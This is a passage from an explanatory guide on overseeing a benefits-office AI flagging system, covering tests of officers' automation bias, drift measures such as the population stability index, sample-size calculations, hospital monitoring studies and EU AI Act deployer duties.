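| 45 minutes | 3,000 | 2.0 |
| 30 minutes | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| 6 minutes | 400 | 0.3 |

An authority under pressure to save money could cut the work from two full-time posts to about a quarter of one and still say that an officer checks every flag.

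The benefit of the extra time depends on how many false flags officers correct. Suppose they correct 50% of the 2,800 false flags when they spend six minutes on each check, and 90% when they spend 30. Then 1,400 false flags would remain after the shorter checks and 280 after the longer ones, and each could mean a wrongly reduced or refused claim. The longer checks would take 1,600 more hours and protect 1,120 more applicants, which is about an hour and 26 minutes of an officer's time for each. Most people would probably consider that a good use of public money when someone's rent is at stake. But this example assumes that officers correct more errors when they have more time, and the authority would have to measure whether they do and by how much.

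Officers can't catch the 800 missed errors by reviewing flags, however careful they are, because none of those errors was flagged. Only the ordinary checks and the weekly audit of unflagged claims can catch them.

### Tests a manual can require

To test its officers, the authority adds closed claims with known outcomes to their queues. Some are correct but falsely flagged, to test for errors of commission, and others contain an error but have no flag, to test for errors of omission. Borrowing the claims from another authority and changing the names helps keep officers from recognising them.

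An officer may get a planted case wrong because it is difficult, not because of automation bias. To distinguish the two, the authority can give the same claims to other officers without showing them the system's flags. If 30% of the officers who see a flag wrongly reduce the claim, compared with 10% of those who don't, the flag probably accounts for the difference. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted automation bias only when the trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion.

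Small tests give imprecise results. If officers catch 36 of 40 planted errors, their score is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%. An unrealistic mix of cases can also change how people behave. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied how a high proportion of cancers affects radiologists, using one cancer case for every healthy one. The Swedish trial found about six cancers per 1,000 women. Officers who suddenly find several errors in one morning may guess they are being tested and work more carefully than usual. Planted cases also cover only the kinds of error that someone has already thought of.

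In a blind second review, a second officer decides a sample of claims without seeing the flag or the first officer's decision. Reviewing 200 claims a year at 45 minutes each takes 150 hours. If the two officers disagree, a third person has to work out who was right. Even if they agree, both may be wrong, for example because they misread the same benefit rule.

The authority can also compare each officer's decisions before and after seeing the system's output. "Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis" recommends recording a clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, and counting changes from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct. The benefits officers already write a first note before the screen shows the reasons for a flag, so the authority could use those notes. But an officer who knows a claim is on the flagged list may already expect an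 error. Mixing some unflagged claims into the list would reduce this problem.

**Override rates.** The authority tracks how often officers dismiss a flag. Since 70% of flags are false, a rate far below 70% means that officers are upholding many false flags. If they dismissed only 30%, they would uphold 2,800 flags, of which at least 1,600 would be false. But a rate of 70% doesn't prove that officers dismiss the right flags, as two imaginary offices show.

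| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---:|---:|
| False flags dismissed | 2,800 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags dismissed | 0 | 800 |
| Override rate | 70% | 70% |
| False flags upheld | 0 | 800 |
| Errors found | 1,200 | 400 |

Office B's officers might be guessing, or they might dismiss flags on applicants they sympathise with and uphold them on others. The authority should therefore check a sample of dismissed and upheld flags and compare the rates for different groups of applicants. Sánchez thinks override rates are worth evaluating as a safety indicator, but stresses that researchers still have to validate them.

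**Time per case.** Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look at the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. A 40-second check is hard to defend if the officer was supposed to read three documents. A long check is weaker evidence, because the officer may have left the file open while doing something else. If managers set a minimum time, some officers will wait for it to pass before submitting their decision.

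Written reasons don't prove that an officer paid attention either. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, recounts a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. An officer with a long queue could likewise ask a chatbot to write the reason for upholding a flag. The authority should check whether the reason refers to something in the applicant's documents that wasn't on the form.

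No single test is enough, but the weaknesses differ, so a manual can combine them. The benefits manual might include this invented clause:

Before first use and once a year afterwards, the authority adds 80 closed claims with known outcomes to the officers' queues. Forty are correct but carry a false flag, and 40 contain a material error but carry no flag. The authority reports the results for the two groups separately, with the number of claims. It does not start using the system if officers uphold more than four of the 40 false flags, and it does not discipline an officer for missing a planted error. Each year, a second officer also decides 200 flagged claims without seeing the flag or the first decision, and a third officer settles any disagreement. The team leader reviews override rates and checking times every three months but does not set a target for either.

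Even if every planted claim took 45 minutes, the yearly test would take only 60 hours, or 4% of one officer's time. The limit of four uncorrected false flags corresponds to correcting 90% of them, though a test this small can't guarantee that rate in daily work. The promise not to discipline officers makes them less likely to hide mistakes or dismiss every flag to be safe. It also helps the authority and the company focus on causes they can change, such as the queue, the screen or the system.

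## Detecting data drift

The error rates in a manual come from the applications the provider tested. After launch, the applicants, the benefit rules and the form can all change while the model stays the same. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which performance got worse over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. We can't infer from this how many systems in use will get worse, but it is a good reason to keep measuring.

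### Three kinds of change

**Data drift** is a change in a system's inputs after testing. For example, the benefits system has data drift if more self-employed people start applying for housing benefit.

A **prevalence shift** is a change in how common the outcome is. For example, the authority might simplify its guidance, so that fewer applicants make mistakes.

**Concept drift** is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Suppose the government stops counting child maintenance as income. Leaving it off an application used to be a material error and no longer is, although the completed form looks the same. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives medical examples of both kinds of drift: new laboratory instruments can shift test values (data drift), and new treatment guidelines can change how those values relate to patients' outcomes (concept drift).

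| Kind of change | Can the authority see it without knowing which applications contain errors? |
|---|---|
| Data drift | Yes, by comparing new forms with those from the test |
| Prevalence shift | Only indirectly, for example because the number of flags falls, which can also have other causes |
| Concept drift | No, if the answers on the forms stay the same |

A drift measure that doesn't use outcomes depends only on the model's inputs and output, so it can't change unless one of them does. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this by simulating pure concept drift in loan data, which left every such measure unchanged. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a simulated drift lowered a model's precision from 78% to below 70%, but tests on its 22 inputs gave no reliable signal. A few alerts went off, but they had also gone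 off before the drift began.

*Agentic systems in computational pathology* notes that a large change in inputs can be benign or harmful, depending on where it falls relative to the model's decision boundary. It also cites research in which mistaking one kind of change for another led to a correction that made the model's probabilities less reliable. An authority therefore needs to identify the kind of change as well as detect it.

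### The population stability index

Banks have a standard measure of data drift. As du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain, a bank may have to wait 12 months to learn which new customers default. Meanwhile, it can check whether its customers still resemble those whose data it used to build the model. The usual tool is the *population stability index*, which is the sum over all groups of:

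(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors are positive when a group's share grows and negative when it shrinks, so their product is never negative. An index of zero means no group's share has changed.

Suppose 60% of applicants in the test were employed, 25% were self-employed and 15% had no earnings. A year later the shares are 45%, 35% and 20%.

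| Group | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Employed | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.288 | 0.043 |
| Self-employed | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.336 | 0.034 |
| No earnings | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.288 | 0.014 |
| **Index** | | | | | **0.091** |

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, so this one would not trigger an alert. But the system wrongly flags 14% of error-free applications from the self-employed and about 5% of those from everyone else. If these false-flag rates and the 5% error rate stay the same, false flags will rise 12%, from 2,800 to about 3,140 a year. At 45 minutes each, the extra checks would take about 250 hours a year.

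The index also does not show whether a change is good or bad. If the self-employed share had fallen to 15%, with 72% employed and 13% without earnings, the index would be about 0.08 and false flags would fall by 12%. A more useful measure is the projected number of false flags, calculated by multiplying each group's expected number of error-free applications by its false-flag rate from the test and adding up the results. This projection needs no new outcome data, but it assumes that the rates still hold.

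The cut-offs are rules of thumb. Du Pisanie and colleagues attribute the usual ones to a textbook on credit scoring, which treats 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change and anything higher as substantial. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical data, puts the upper limit at 0.2. Neither limit depends on the number of cases or the number of groups they fall into, although both affect how much the index varies by chance.

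When nothing has changed and the sample is large, the index multiplied by the number of new cases, *n*, roughly follows a chi-square distribution. With three groups, chance alone would push the index above 5.99 ÷ *n* only one time in 20. For a month's 3,333 applications, that limit is 0.0018. The index of 0.09 is about 50 times that limit, so the change in applicants is real even though it is too small to trigger the customary alarm.

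A statistical test is not enough on its own, because in a large enough sample it will detect changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 customers, half of them men. If the share of men rises to 50.5%, a standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, with a p-value of 0.15%, though few people would rebuild a model over so small a change.

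Small samples cause false alarms. The authority receives about 160 applications each working day. If it sorted the answers to one question into ten groups and calculated the index daily, chance alone would push the index above 0.1 about one day in 15. If it tracked several questions, it would get a false alarm most weeks.

Singh (2026) measured this effect in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, using a public dataset on people's incomes. On each of 30 simulated days, the program drew a new sample from unchanged data and compared it with the original on 14 inputs. The alarm threshold for the index was 0.2.

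| Records a day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---:|---:|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 or more | 0.0 |

Another common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every sample size. A third method gave few false alarms but missed almost all the drift that Singh later introduced. A low false-alarm rate therefore means little unless the manual also states what the method can detect. The experiment used only one dataset, so the threshold of about 200 records may not apply elsewhere. The benefits authority can largely avoid the problem by calculating the index monthly.

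*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one small group can dominate the index and cause a false alarm. If the authority adds "platform worker" to the form, that group's old share is zero and the index becomes infinite. Rewording the question about self-employment may also move some people from one group to another, even though the applicants are the same. The index can't distinguish a change in the applicants from a change in how the form describes them.

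### When errors become less common

The benefits system would be less precise at a second authority where a smaller share of applications contain errors. Its precision can also fall over time at the first authority if errors become less common there, even if the model works as before. Suppose the share of applications with errors drops from 5% to 2%, or 800 of the 40,000. The system still catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 7.4% of error-free applications.

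- correct flags: 60% of 800 = 480
- false flags: 7.4% of 39,200 ≈ 2,890
- precision: 480 ÷ 3,370 ≈ 14%

Six in seven flags are now wrong, up from seven in ten. Retraining might not help, because the model detects errors as well as it did before. An authority that looked only at precision could easily conclude that the model had broken. It also needs the sensitivity and the false-flag rate to check this, because a change in prevalence alone does not affect them.

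Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients who may need extra care. They recalculated the scores of more than five million veterans a year with the original formula, so the model stayed fixed. Between 2017 and 2021, the share of veterans who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. The model's precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, but the share of real cases it identified did not change notably. By 2021 it was producing an estimated 18,288 more false positives.

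With the original sensitivity and false-positive rate, the drop in prevalence alone would have lowered precision to about 14.9%, which accounts for most of the decline. The health service also contributed by treating the 10% of veterans with the highest scores as high-risk, so it flagged about as many people as before although fewer of them had a bad outcome.

Nineteen of the model's inputs also shifted, including the numbers of office visits and hospital stays. The researchers retrained the model on the 2016 data without the inputs they associated with the drift, but this did not reduce the drift. Most of the change came with the COVID-19 pandemic, and they found no significant drift in the years before it.

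### How many cases to check

A change in a small sample may be due to chance. If the authority checks 20 flags and confirms an error in four, the measured precision is 20%. But a system with a true precision of 30% would score 20% or lower in almost a quarter of such samples.

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the formula for the number of cases needed to detect a change in a proportion:

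n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the old proportion and p₁ is the new one that the authority wants to detect. The value of z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm. It is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm in one test out of 20 when nothing has changed. The test is one-sided because the authority is looking only for a change for the worse. The value of z₂ sets the *power*, the probability of detecting a real change of the chosen size, and is 0.842 for a power of 80%.

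For a fall in precision from 30% to 20%, the calculation is:

- 1.645 × √(0.30 × 0.70) = 0.754
- 0.842 × √(0.20 × 0.80) = 0.337
- n = (1.091 ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 119

The formula is an approximation, and NIST passes on a recommendation to add 1 ÷ (the size of the change), which brings the result to 129. The table gives results with and without this addition for changes of other sizes. The *missed-error rate* is the share of unflagged applications that contain a material error, originally 800 out of 36,000.

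| Change to detect | Cases needed | With the correction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision falls from 30% to 14% | 43 | 49 |
| Precision falls from 30% to 20% | 119 | 129 |
| Precision falls from 30% to 27.7% | about 2,360 | about 2,410 |
| Missed-error rate rises from 2.2% to 3.3% | about 1,250 | about 1,340 |
| Missed-error rate rises from 2.2% to 4.4% | about 350 | about 395 |

The growing share of self-employed applicants would cause the fall to 27.7%. Detecting that fall through precision would require more than six months of flags, whereas counting applicants by group would reveal the cause within a month.

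Officers decide 119 flagged claims in about eight working days, so their dismissal rate gives an early signal, but it also reflects their own mistakes. The blind second reviews give better evidence but cover only 200 claims a year, so the authority would need about seven months to collect 119.

Missed errors take far longer to measure. At ten unflagged applications a week, the authority would need about 2.4 years to check 1,250. To finish in one year, it would have to check 24 a week, which at 45 minutes each would take about 940 hours, or more than half of one officer's working time. Missed errors would meanwhile have risen from 800 to 1,200 a year, so the authority might reasonably decide that the larger audit is worth the time. If it keeps the smaller audit, it should know that it can't detect a rise of this size quickly.

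### Late outcomes

Nobody can calculate an error rate until the outcomes are known. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a model handled 300 cases a day, and a one-week delay in learning the outcomes made alerts lag several steps behind the drift. In the benefits case, an officer normally settles a flagged claim within days, but an error in an unflagged claim may surface only at a yearly review. If the system started missing more errors in June, the reviews might not show it until the following June.

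Delays can also distort recent figures. Suppose 333 flags in March include 100 real errors, so precision is 30%. Officers can dismiss many false flags on the day they open the file, but confirming an error often means waiting for a document. By the end of the month they have dismissed 160 flags and confirmed 40 errors, with 133 claims still open. Precision appears to be 40 ÷ 200, or 20%, and an alarm goes off although nothing has changed. The authority should compare months only after officers have had the same time to decide every claim, say six weeks.

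While outcomes are missing, *TRIAGE* recommends monitoring substitutes such as the spread of predicted risks, the model's confidence and the inputs. It also recommends periodically testing the model on newly collected cases, and warns that stable overall figures can hide drift within a vulnerable group. The substitutes help detect data drift early, but they can't replace outcomes for detecting concept drift.

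### When the flags decide what becomes known

Some outcomes are never observed because an earlier decision determines which ones anyone can see, a problem researchers call *selective labels*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the machine-learning version to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, and a closely related problem in medicine, verification bias, to 1983. Verification bias occurs when doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they selected for further examination, which makes a test look more or less accurate than it is. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in custody, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court.

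In the benefits case, the system's own flags have this effect. Suppose a new question on the form confuses applicants and leads to 400 extra errors a year, none of which the system flags. If the authority learns the truth only about flagged claims, it will notice nothing:

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flags | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Correct flags | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Precision | 30% | 30% |
| Missed errors | 800 | 1,200 |
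| Sensitivity | 60% | 50% |

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) explains that such a blind spot can last because the organisation has no outcomes for the unselected cases with which to correct the model. Retraining could make the problem worse if the company recorded every unflagged application as correct, because the next version would learn to treat the new kind of error as correct.

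Selection can also make a sound model look worse than it is. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) points out that doctors who follow a model's advice change which patients they test, and so which outcomes the hospital records. Someone monitoring the model might wrongly conclude that it has deteriorated and withdraw it. For example, a score that separates good from bad applications well across all 40,000 will look weaker if the authority has outcomes only for those that scored above 70, because those applications are more alike.

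The weekly random audit of unflagged claims is the most direct remedy. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* likewise proposes that, in hospitals where AI reports normal X-rays on its own, radiologists read a random sample of the images the AI called normal. It considers voluntary incident reports insufficient because staff report few problems with medical devices.

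The selection has to be random. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) sets out conditions under which audits of fraud decisions can support a statistical guarantee. They include giving every case the same chance of selection and choosing the period to analyse without looking at the errors found in it. A team leader who picks files that look interesting, or skips the thickest ones on a busy day, would not be giving every case the same chance. The study's audits were simulated, so it does not show that a real office would meet these conditions.

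### What monitoring has found in hospitals

The first COVID-19 wave, in spring 2020, is an early example of sudden drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. The share of patients in the 24 hospitals who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

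The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were right. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been justified, though the added work was still a problem for nurses. Counting alerts doesn't require outcome data, so it can reveal a sudden change quickly. Here, the daily share was already 15% two weeks after the first case. But the count can't distinguish a failing model from a sicker group of patients.

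More recent work describes routine monitoring. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, report on 17 algorithms that the Mayo Clinic built for its own radiology departments and runs more than 10,000 times a week. Staff receive automatic alerts about technical failures every day, examine trends every week and review each algorithm every year. Most of the problems they describe came from the surrounding equipment and software:

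- Weekly use of one algorithm fell to zero because someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the scans no longer reached the algorithm.
- Another algorithm stopped receiving images after a change in the technical architecture.
- A third often failed on images from new scanners, which were larger and had thinner slices than those used in development. When it failed, the median time specialists needed to prepare the images rose from 19 to 44 minutes.

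None of these discoveries required an advanced drift test. The first two came from counting how often the software ran. The team found the third only when it analysed error reports together at the annual review, because each report had looked unique on its own. Cook and colleagues described their own programme without a comparison group, so their account can't show how many problems the monitoring missed.

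In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a more elaborate method on past records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted deaths in hospital, and the method looked for drift without using outcomes. It detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and these changes coincided with worse predictions for some groups of patients. The method found no shift when two hospitals upgraded a test for heart damage. It missed the arrival of COVID-19 when the researchers compared long periods, but detected it in April 2020 when they used a moving window of 14 days. A long window can average out a short, severe change, but a short window contains fewer cases and so gives more false alarms. Subasri and colleagues stress that each task needs its own drift threshold.

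Evidence on how monitoring methods perform in live use is still scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, only nine evaluated it in live use, and 45 reported no formal evaluation. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on methods. A provider can't justify a threshold solely because it is the monitoring tool's default.

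### What the manual must specify

**Baseline data.** The manual should identify the model version and the set of applications that later figures will be compared with. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends keeping a locked version of the model and a record of the data behind it for each release. The baseline shouldn't move every month. If the self-employed share rose from 25% to 35% in ten equal monthly steps, an index that compared each month only with the previous month would stay near 0.001 and never set off an alarm. Some measures also need a seasonal baseline, because applications in April, when benefit rates change, may differ from those in October. The Mayo Clinic team bases its limits for usage counts on earlier years' counts and its limits for image settings on the data used in development.

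The authority needs at least one measure each for inputs, outputs, precision and missed errors. It should not rely on the average score alone, because two changes in the applicants can cancel each other out in that average, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out. The manual should also list the groups for which the authority repeats each measure.

How often to check for drift depends on how fast harm can build up and how soon there are enough cases for a reliable measurement. A weekly count of flags is useful, but a monthly precision figure based on 17 blind reviews would mostly reflect chance.

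Deployment guidance should give, for each threshold, the harm it is meant to prevent, the expected number of false alarms and the size of change it can detect. Ten measures tested monthly at the 5% level would produce about six false alarms a year even if nothing changed. Testing at the 0.5% level would cut this to fewer than one, but detecting a fall in precision from 30% to 20% would then take about 230 flags instead of 119.

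For the benefits system, the monitoring page might contain these invented entries:

| Measure | Baseline | Frequency | Alarm | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on the form | Answers in the test data | Daily | Any answer that did not occur in the test | The company has no error rate for it |
| Number of flags | 80 a week | Weekly | More than 100 | Two officers can check 80; chance alone would cause an alarm less than once a year |
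| False flags projected from the mix of applicants | 2,800 a year | Monthly | More than 2,940 | The extra 140 checks would take 105 hours that the officers do not have |
| Precision | 30% | Yearly, from 200 blind reviews | 48 or fewer correct flags | False alarm in fewer than one year in 20; detects a fall to 20% more than nine times in ten |
| Missed errors | 2.2% of unflagged applications | Yearly, from 520 audited applications | 18 or more errors | False alarm in about one year in 20; detects a doubling almost nine times in ten |

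The last alarm would detect a rise in missed errors from 2.2% to 3.3% a little less than half the time. The manual should state this next to the threshold, so that nobody takes a year without an alarm as proof that the rate of missed errors hasn't risen.

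## Assigning the monitoring work and acting on what it finds

A drift alarm helps applicants only if someone reads it, can tell a fault from chance and has permission to switch the system off. Few people can do all three, so the manual should name a post and a deputy for each task. It should not just say "The authority will monitor performance", because that assigns the work to nobody in particular.

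### The expertise each task needs

Reviewers need to know housing-benefit law to judge whether a flagged application contains a material error. Every error rate depends on these judgements, so a reviewer who misreads a rule distorts all the figures. Whoever interprets the figures needs to know enough statistics to recognise, for example, that 50 correct flags out of 200 is within the normal range for a system with 30% precision, but 44 is not.

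Tracing a fault takes technical skill, often in the software around the model, where the Mayo Clinic's radiology team found most of its problems. Stopping the system mainly takes authority. In the benefits case, the manual might divide the work like this:

| Task | Post | Expertise | Power | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Decide sampled claims without seeing the flags | Senior benefits officers | Housing-benefit law and how people fill in the form | Record whether a claim contains an error | 540 |
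| Watch the weekly number of flags and collect officers' complaints | Team leader on duty | The office's normal workload | Switch off the flags for the whole office | 52 |
| Calculate error rates and drift measures | Data analyst from another department | Sampling, confidence intervals, the manual's alarm limits | Declare an alarm and order more reviews | 72 |
| Trace faults | Case-software administrator, with a named engineer at the company | The path of the data from form to model to screen | Hold back a software update until someone has tested the flags | As needed |
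| Decide on a longer suspension and on restarting | Head of benefits | Effects on applicants, the contract, legal duties | Suspend, or restart with the analyst's written agreement | As needed |

The 540 hours cover the 520 unflagged claims and 200 blind reviews in the monitoring plan, at 45 minutes each. With 60 hours for the yearly test of the officers, monitoring takes about 720 hours a year, or nearly half of a full-time post. An authority that budgets only for the two officers who check flags will have nobody to do the monitoring.

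One person can stop the flags, but restarting them requires two people. On an average day about five of the 16 flags are correct, so stopping the system for a day unnecessarily loses at most five useful prompts, while leaving a faulty system running can delay many people's rent money. The head of benefits may have chosen the system and promised savings from it, which is a good reason to choose the analyst from another department.

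### What the law requires of staff

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's page, requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A trained officer who needs a manager's permission to dismiss a flag lacks authority. If officers can dismiss flags themselves but have only six minutes for each claim, they arguably lack support.

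The skills requirement applies to the people who oversee the system, but the separate duty to monitor it, in Article 26(5), doesn't specify any skills. An authority could train its officers well and still send the drift figures to someone who can't interpret them, so the manual has to specify the skills needed for monitoring. Under Article 26(4), a deployer that controls the input data must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The authority controls its application form, so whoever redesigns the form should tell the analyst first.

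These duties start in December 2027 for systems like this one. The duty on *AI literacy* in Article 4 already applies, and it covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough knowledge of AI. Since July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and under the amended text, on EUR-Lex, they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller businesses in particular.

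That is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements. In the benefits system, the change mostly affects staff outside the oversight team, such as a payments clerk who sees the flags and could mistake them for findings of fraud. Article 26(2) does not cover the clerk, and an authority might now try to satisfy Article 4 with a link to a short video. The manual can require training for everyone who sees a flag.

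The Canadian Directive requires enough training for employees to "review, explain and oversee" the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text sets out what this means at each impact level:

| Level | Training requirement |
|---|---|
| I | None |
| II | Documentation on the system's design and functionality |
| III | The same documentation, and completed training courses |
| IV | The same documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify that staff completed them |

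When the deduction for safeguards moves the housing-benefit system from level III to level II, the 2023 text no longer requires officers to take a course. They would need only the documentation, although they would be checking the same claims.

Staff may also need data that the authority does not normally use. To find out whether the system wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than others, the analyst has to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU law protects as a special category of personal data. The new Article 4a allows but does not require deployers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including anonymised data, would not work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

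### Whether deployers have the skills

American hospitals provide some of the best evidence, and it is discouraging. In early 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues at the University of Minnesota published a study in *Health Affairs*. It used a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. The most common uses were predicting how inpatients' health will develop (92%), identifying high-risk outpatients (79%) and helping with scheduling (51%), according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health.

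Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025) reports that 61% of the hospitals that used such models said they had tested them for accuracy, and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive specifies that these tests used the hospitals' own data. Results for the first Epic sepsis model varied widely between hospitals, so another hospital's result is a poor substitute for testing locally.

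Hospitals were more likely to test their predictive models if they had built them themselves, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals using a model from the supplier of their records system tested less often, although they probably knew less about how it worked. A hospital that can afford to build a model can probably also afford statisticians to test it, so the difference doesn't prove that buying a model makes a hospital careless.

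The survey may overstate what hospitals do, because they reported on themselves and a single small test before launch could count. The figures also don't show how many hospitals kept monitoring their models after launch. The data are from 2023, so practice may have changed. Even so, a local benefits office probably has fewer statisticians than a hospital.

### What a small deployer can do

At the usual rates, the system raises 400 flags a year for a small authority with 4,000 applications. Officers spend 300 hours checking them and can find 120 errors. The samples needed to detect a given change in the system don't shrink in proportion to the number of applications, so the authority still needs about 540 hours of audits and blind reviews to get the same warning as its larger neighbour, almost twice the time it spends on the flags.

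**Provider-run monitoring** would relieve the authority of some of this work. Article 72, reprinted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. A provider can also compare its customers and notice when one council's flags suddenly double.

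The company doesn't know which flags were correct unless the authority tells it, and it has a commercial reason to explain away bad results. The authority also keeps its duty to monitor. A sensible contract would have the company do the calculations while the authority's officers draw the random sample and decide the claims. The company and the authority should see the results at the same time.

The provider must monitor the system according to a written plan. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding act by 2 February 2026 with a template for this plan and a list of its contents. The July 2026 amendment replaced this requirement with guidance that includes a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. According to the amendment's preamble, this lets providers adapt monitoring to their organisation. However, the change may make it harder for buyers to compare plans, and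 providers of benefits systems will get the template only three months before their main duties begin. The plan is part of the technical file, so the authority should secure a copy through the contract.

Shared services would reduce the workload further. If ten small authorities used the same version and pooled their samples, each would need to contribute only 52 audits and 20 blind reviews a year, which would take 54 hours. They could also employ one analyst between them. But a fault in one authority's case software could go unnoticed in the pooled average, and that authority's 20 reviews would be too few to reveal it. Each authority would still need to watch its own weekly number of flags, which takes little time.

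The Stanford researcher Nigam Shah recommends a similar approach for hospitals in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare algorithms don't always need to be generalizable*. Shah argues that companies have an incentive to build a model once and sell it many times, and then have to list many conditions under which it may not work. He says hospitals should instead insist on procedures they can share, such as the University of Chicago's playbook for evaluating bias, and use them to train and test models locally. Each hospital would then not have to design its own test, though someone there would still have to run it.

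**Not deploying** is the third option. The small authority would spend 840 hours on flags and monitoring together. In the same time it could make 1,120 random checks, which would find about 56 errors, less than half the 120 that the system finds. The system is therefore worth the monitoring time if it performs as tested. If its precision fell below 14%, random checks would find more errors. An authority that can't spare the time for monitoring and has no partners would not know whether precision had fallen that low, so it should not deploy the system.

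### From an alarm to a restart

The manual should set out in advance how to respond to an alarm: confirm it, limit use, tell the provider, suspend, report, fix, revalidate and resume. For example, if the larger authority's yearly blind review found only 44 correct flags out of 200, the result would be below the alarm limit of 48 and would trigger this response.

The analyst checks that the reviewers have finished every claim, because late outcomes can make precision look worse, and then separates the results by group. Of the 119 flags on employed people and those without earnings, 41 were correct, close to the expected number. Of the 81 flags on self-employed people, only three were correct, compared with about 15 expected from the test results. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap. In April the government changed how councils average self-employed income, and the model still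 reflects the old method.

If the alarm had indicated that people might lose their homes, the team leader should have switched off the flags without waiting for the analyst to confirm anything. In this case, a few days' delay is acceptable.

Limiting use means switching off the flags only for self-employed applicants, if the company has built a switch for this. Their claims go through the ordinary checks, and the officers' screen shows "not assessed". The authority reports the fault to the company the same day, giving the software version, the dates, the breakdown by group and a few examples without names. The company can then warn other councils, which may have the same fault.

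Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it according to the instructions may create a risk. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. A risk here roughly means a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is acceptable for the system's purpose.

The authority doesn't have to prove that anyone has suffered harm, because the article uses the word "may". The Act gives no number, so the manual should set a threshold. For example, it could require suspension if fewer than 14% of flags are correct, or if any refusal based on a faulty flag has cost someone a tenancy. The article also refers to suspending "that system", so if the legal test is met, switching off the flags for one group may not be enough. The article concerns use that follows the instructions,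 so if officers caused the harm by refusing claims without reading them, the authority has to correct its own practice under Article 26(1). It may still be wise to stop the flags while it does.

**Reporting a serious incident**

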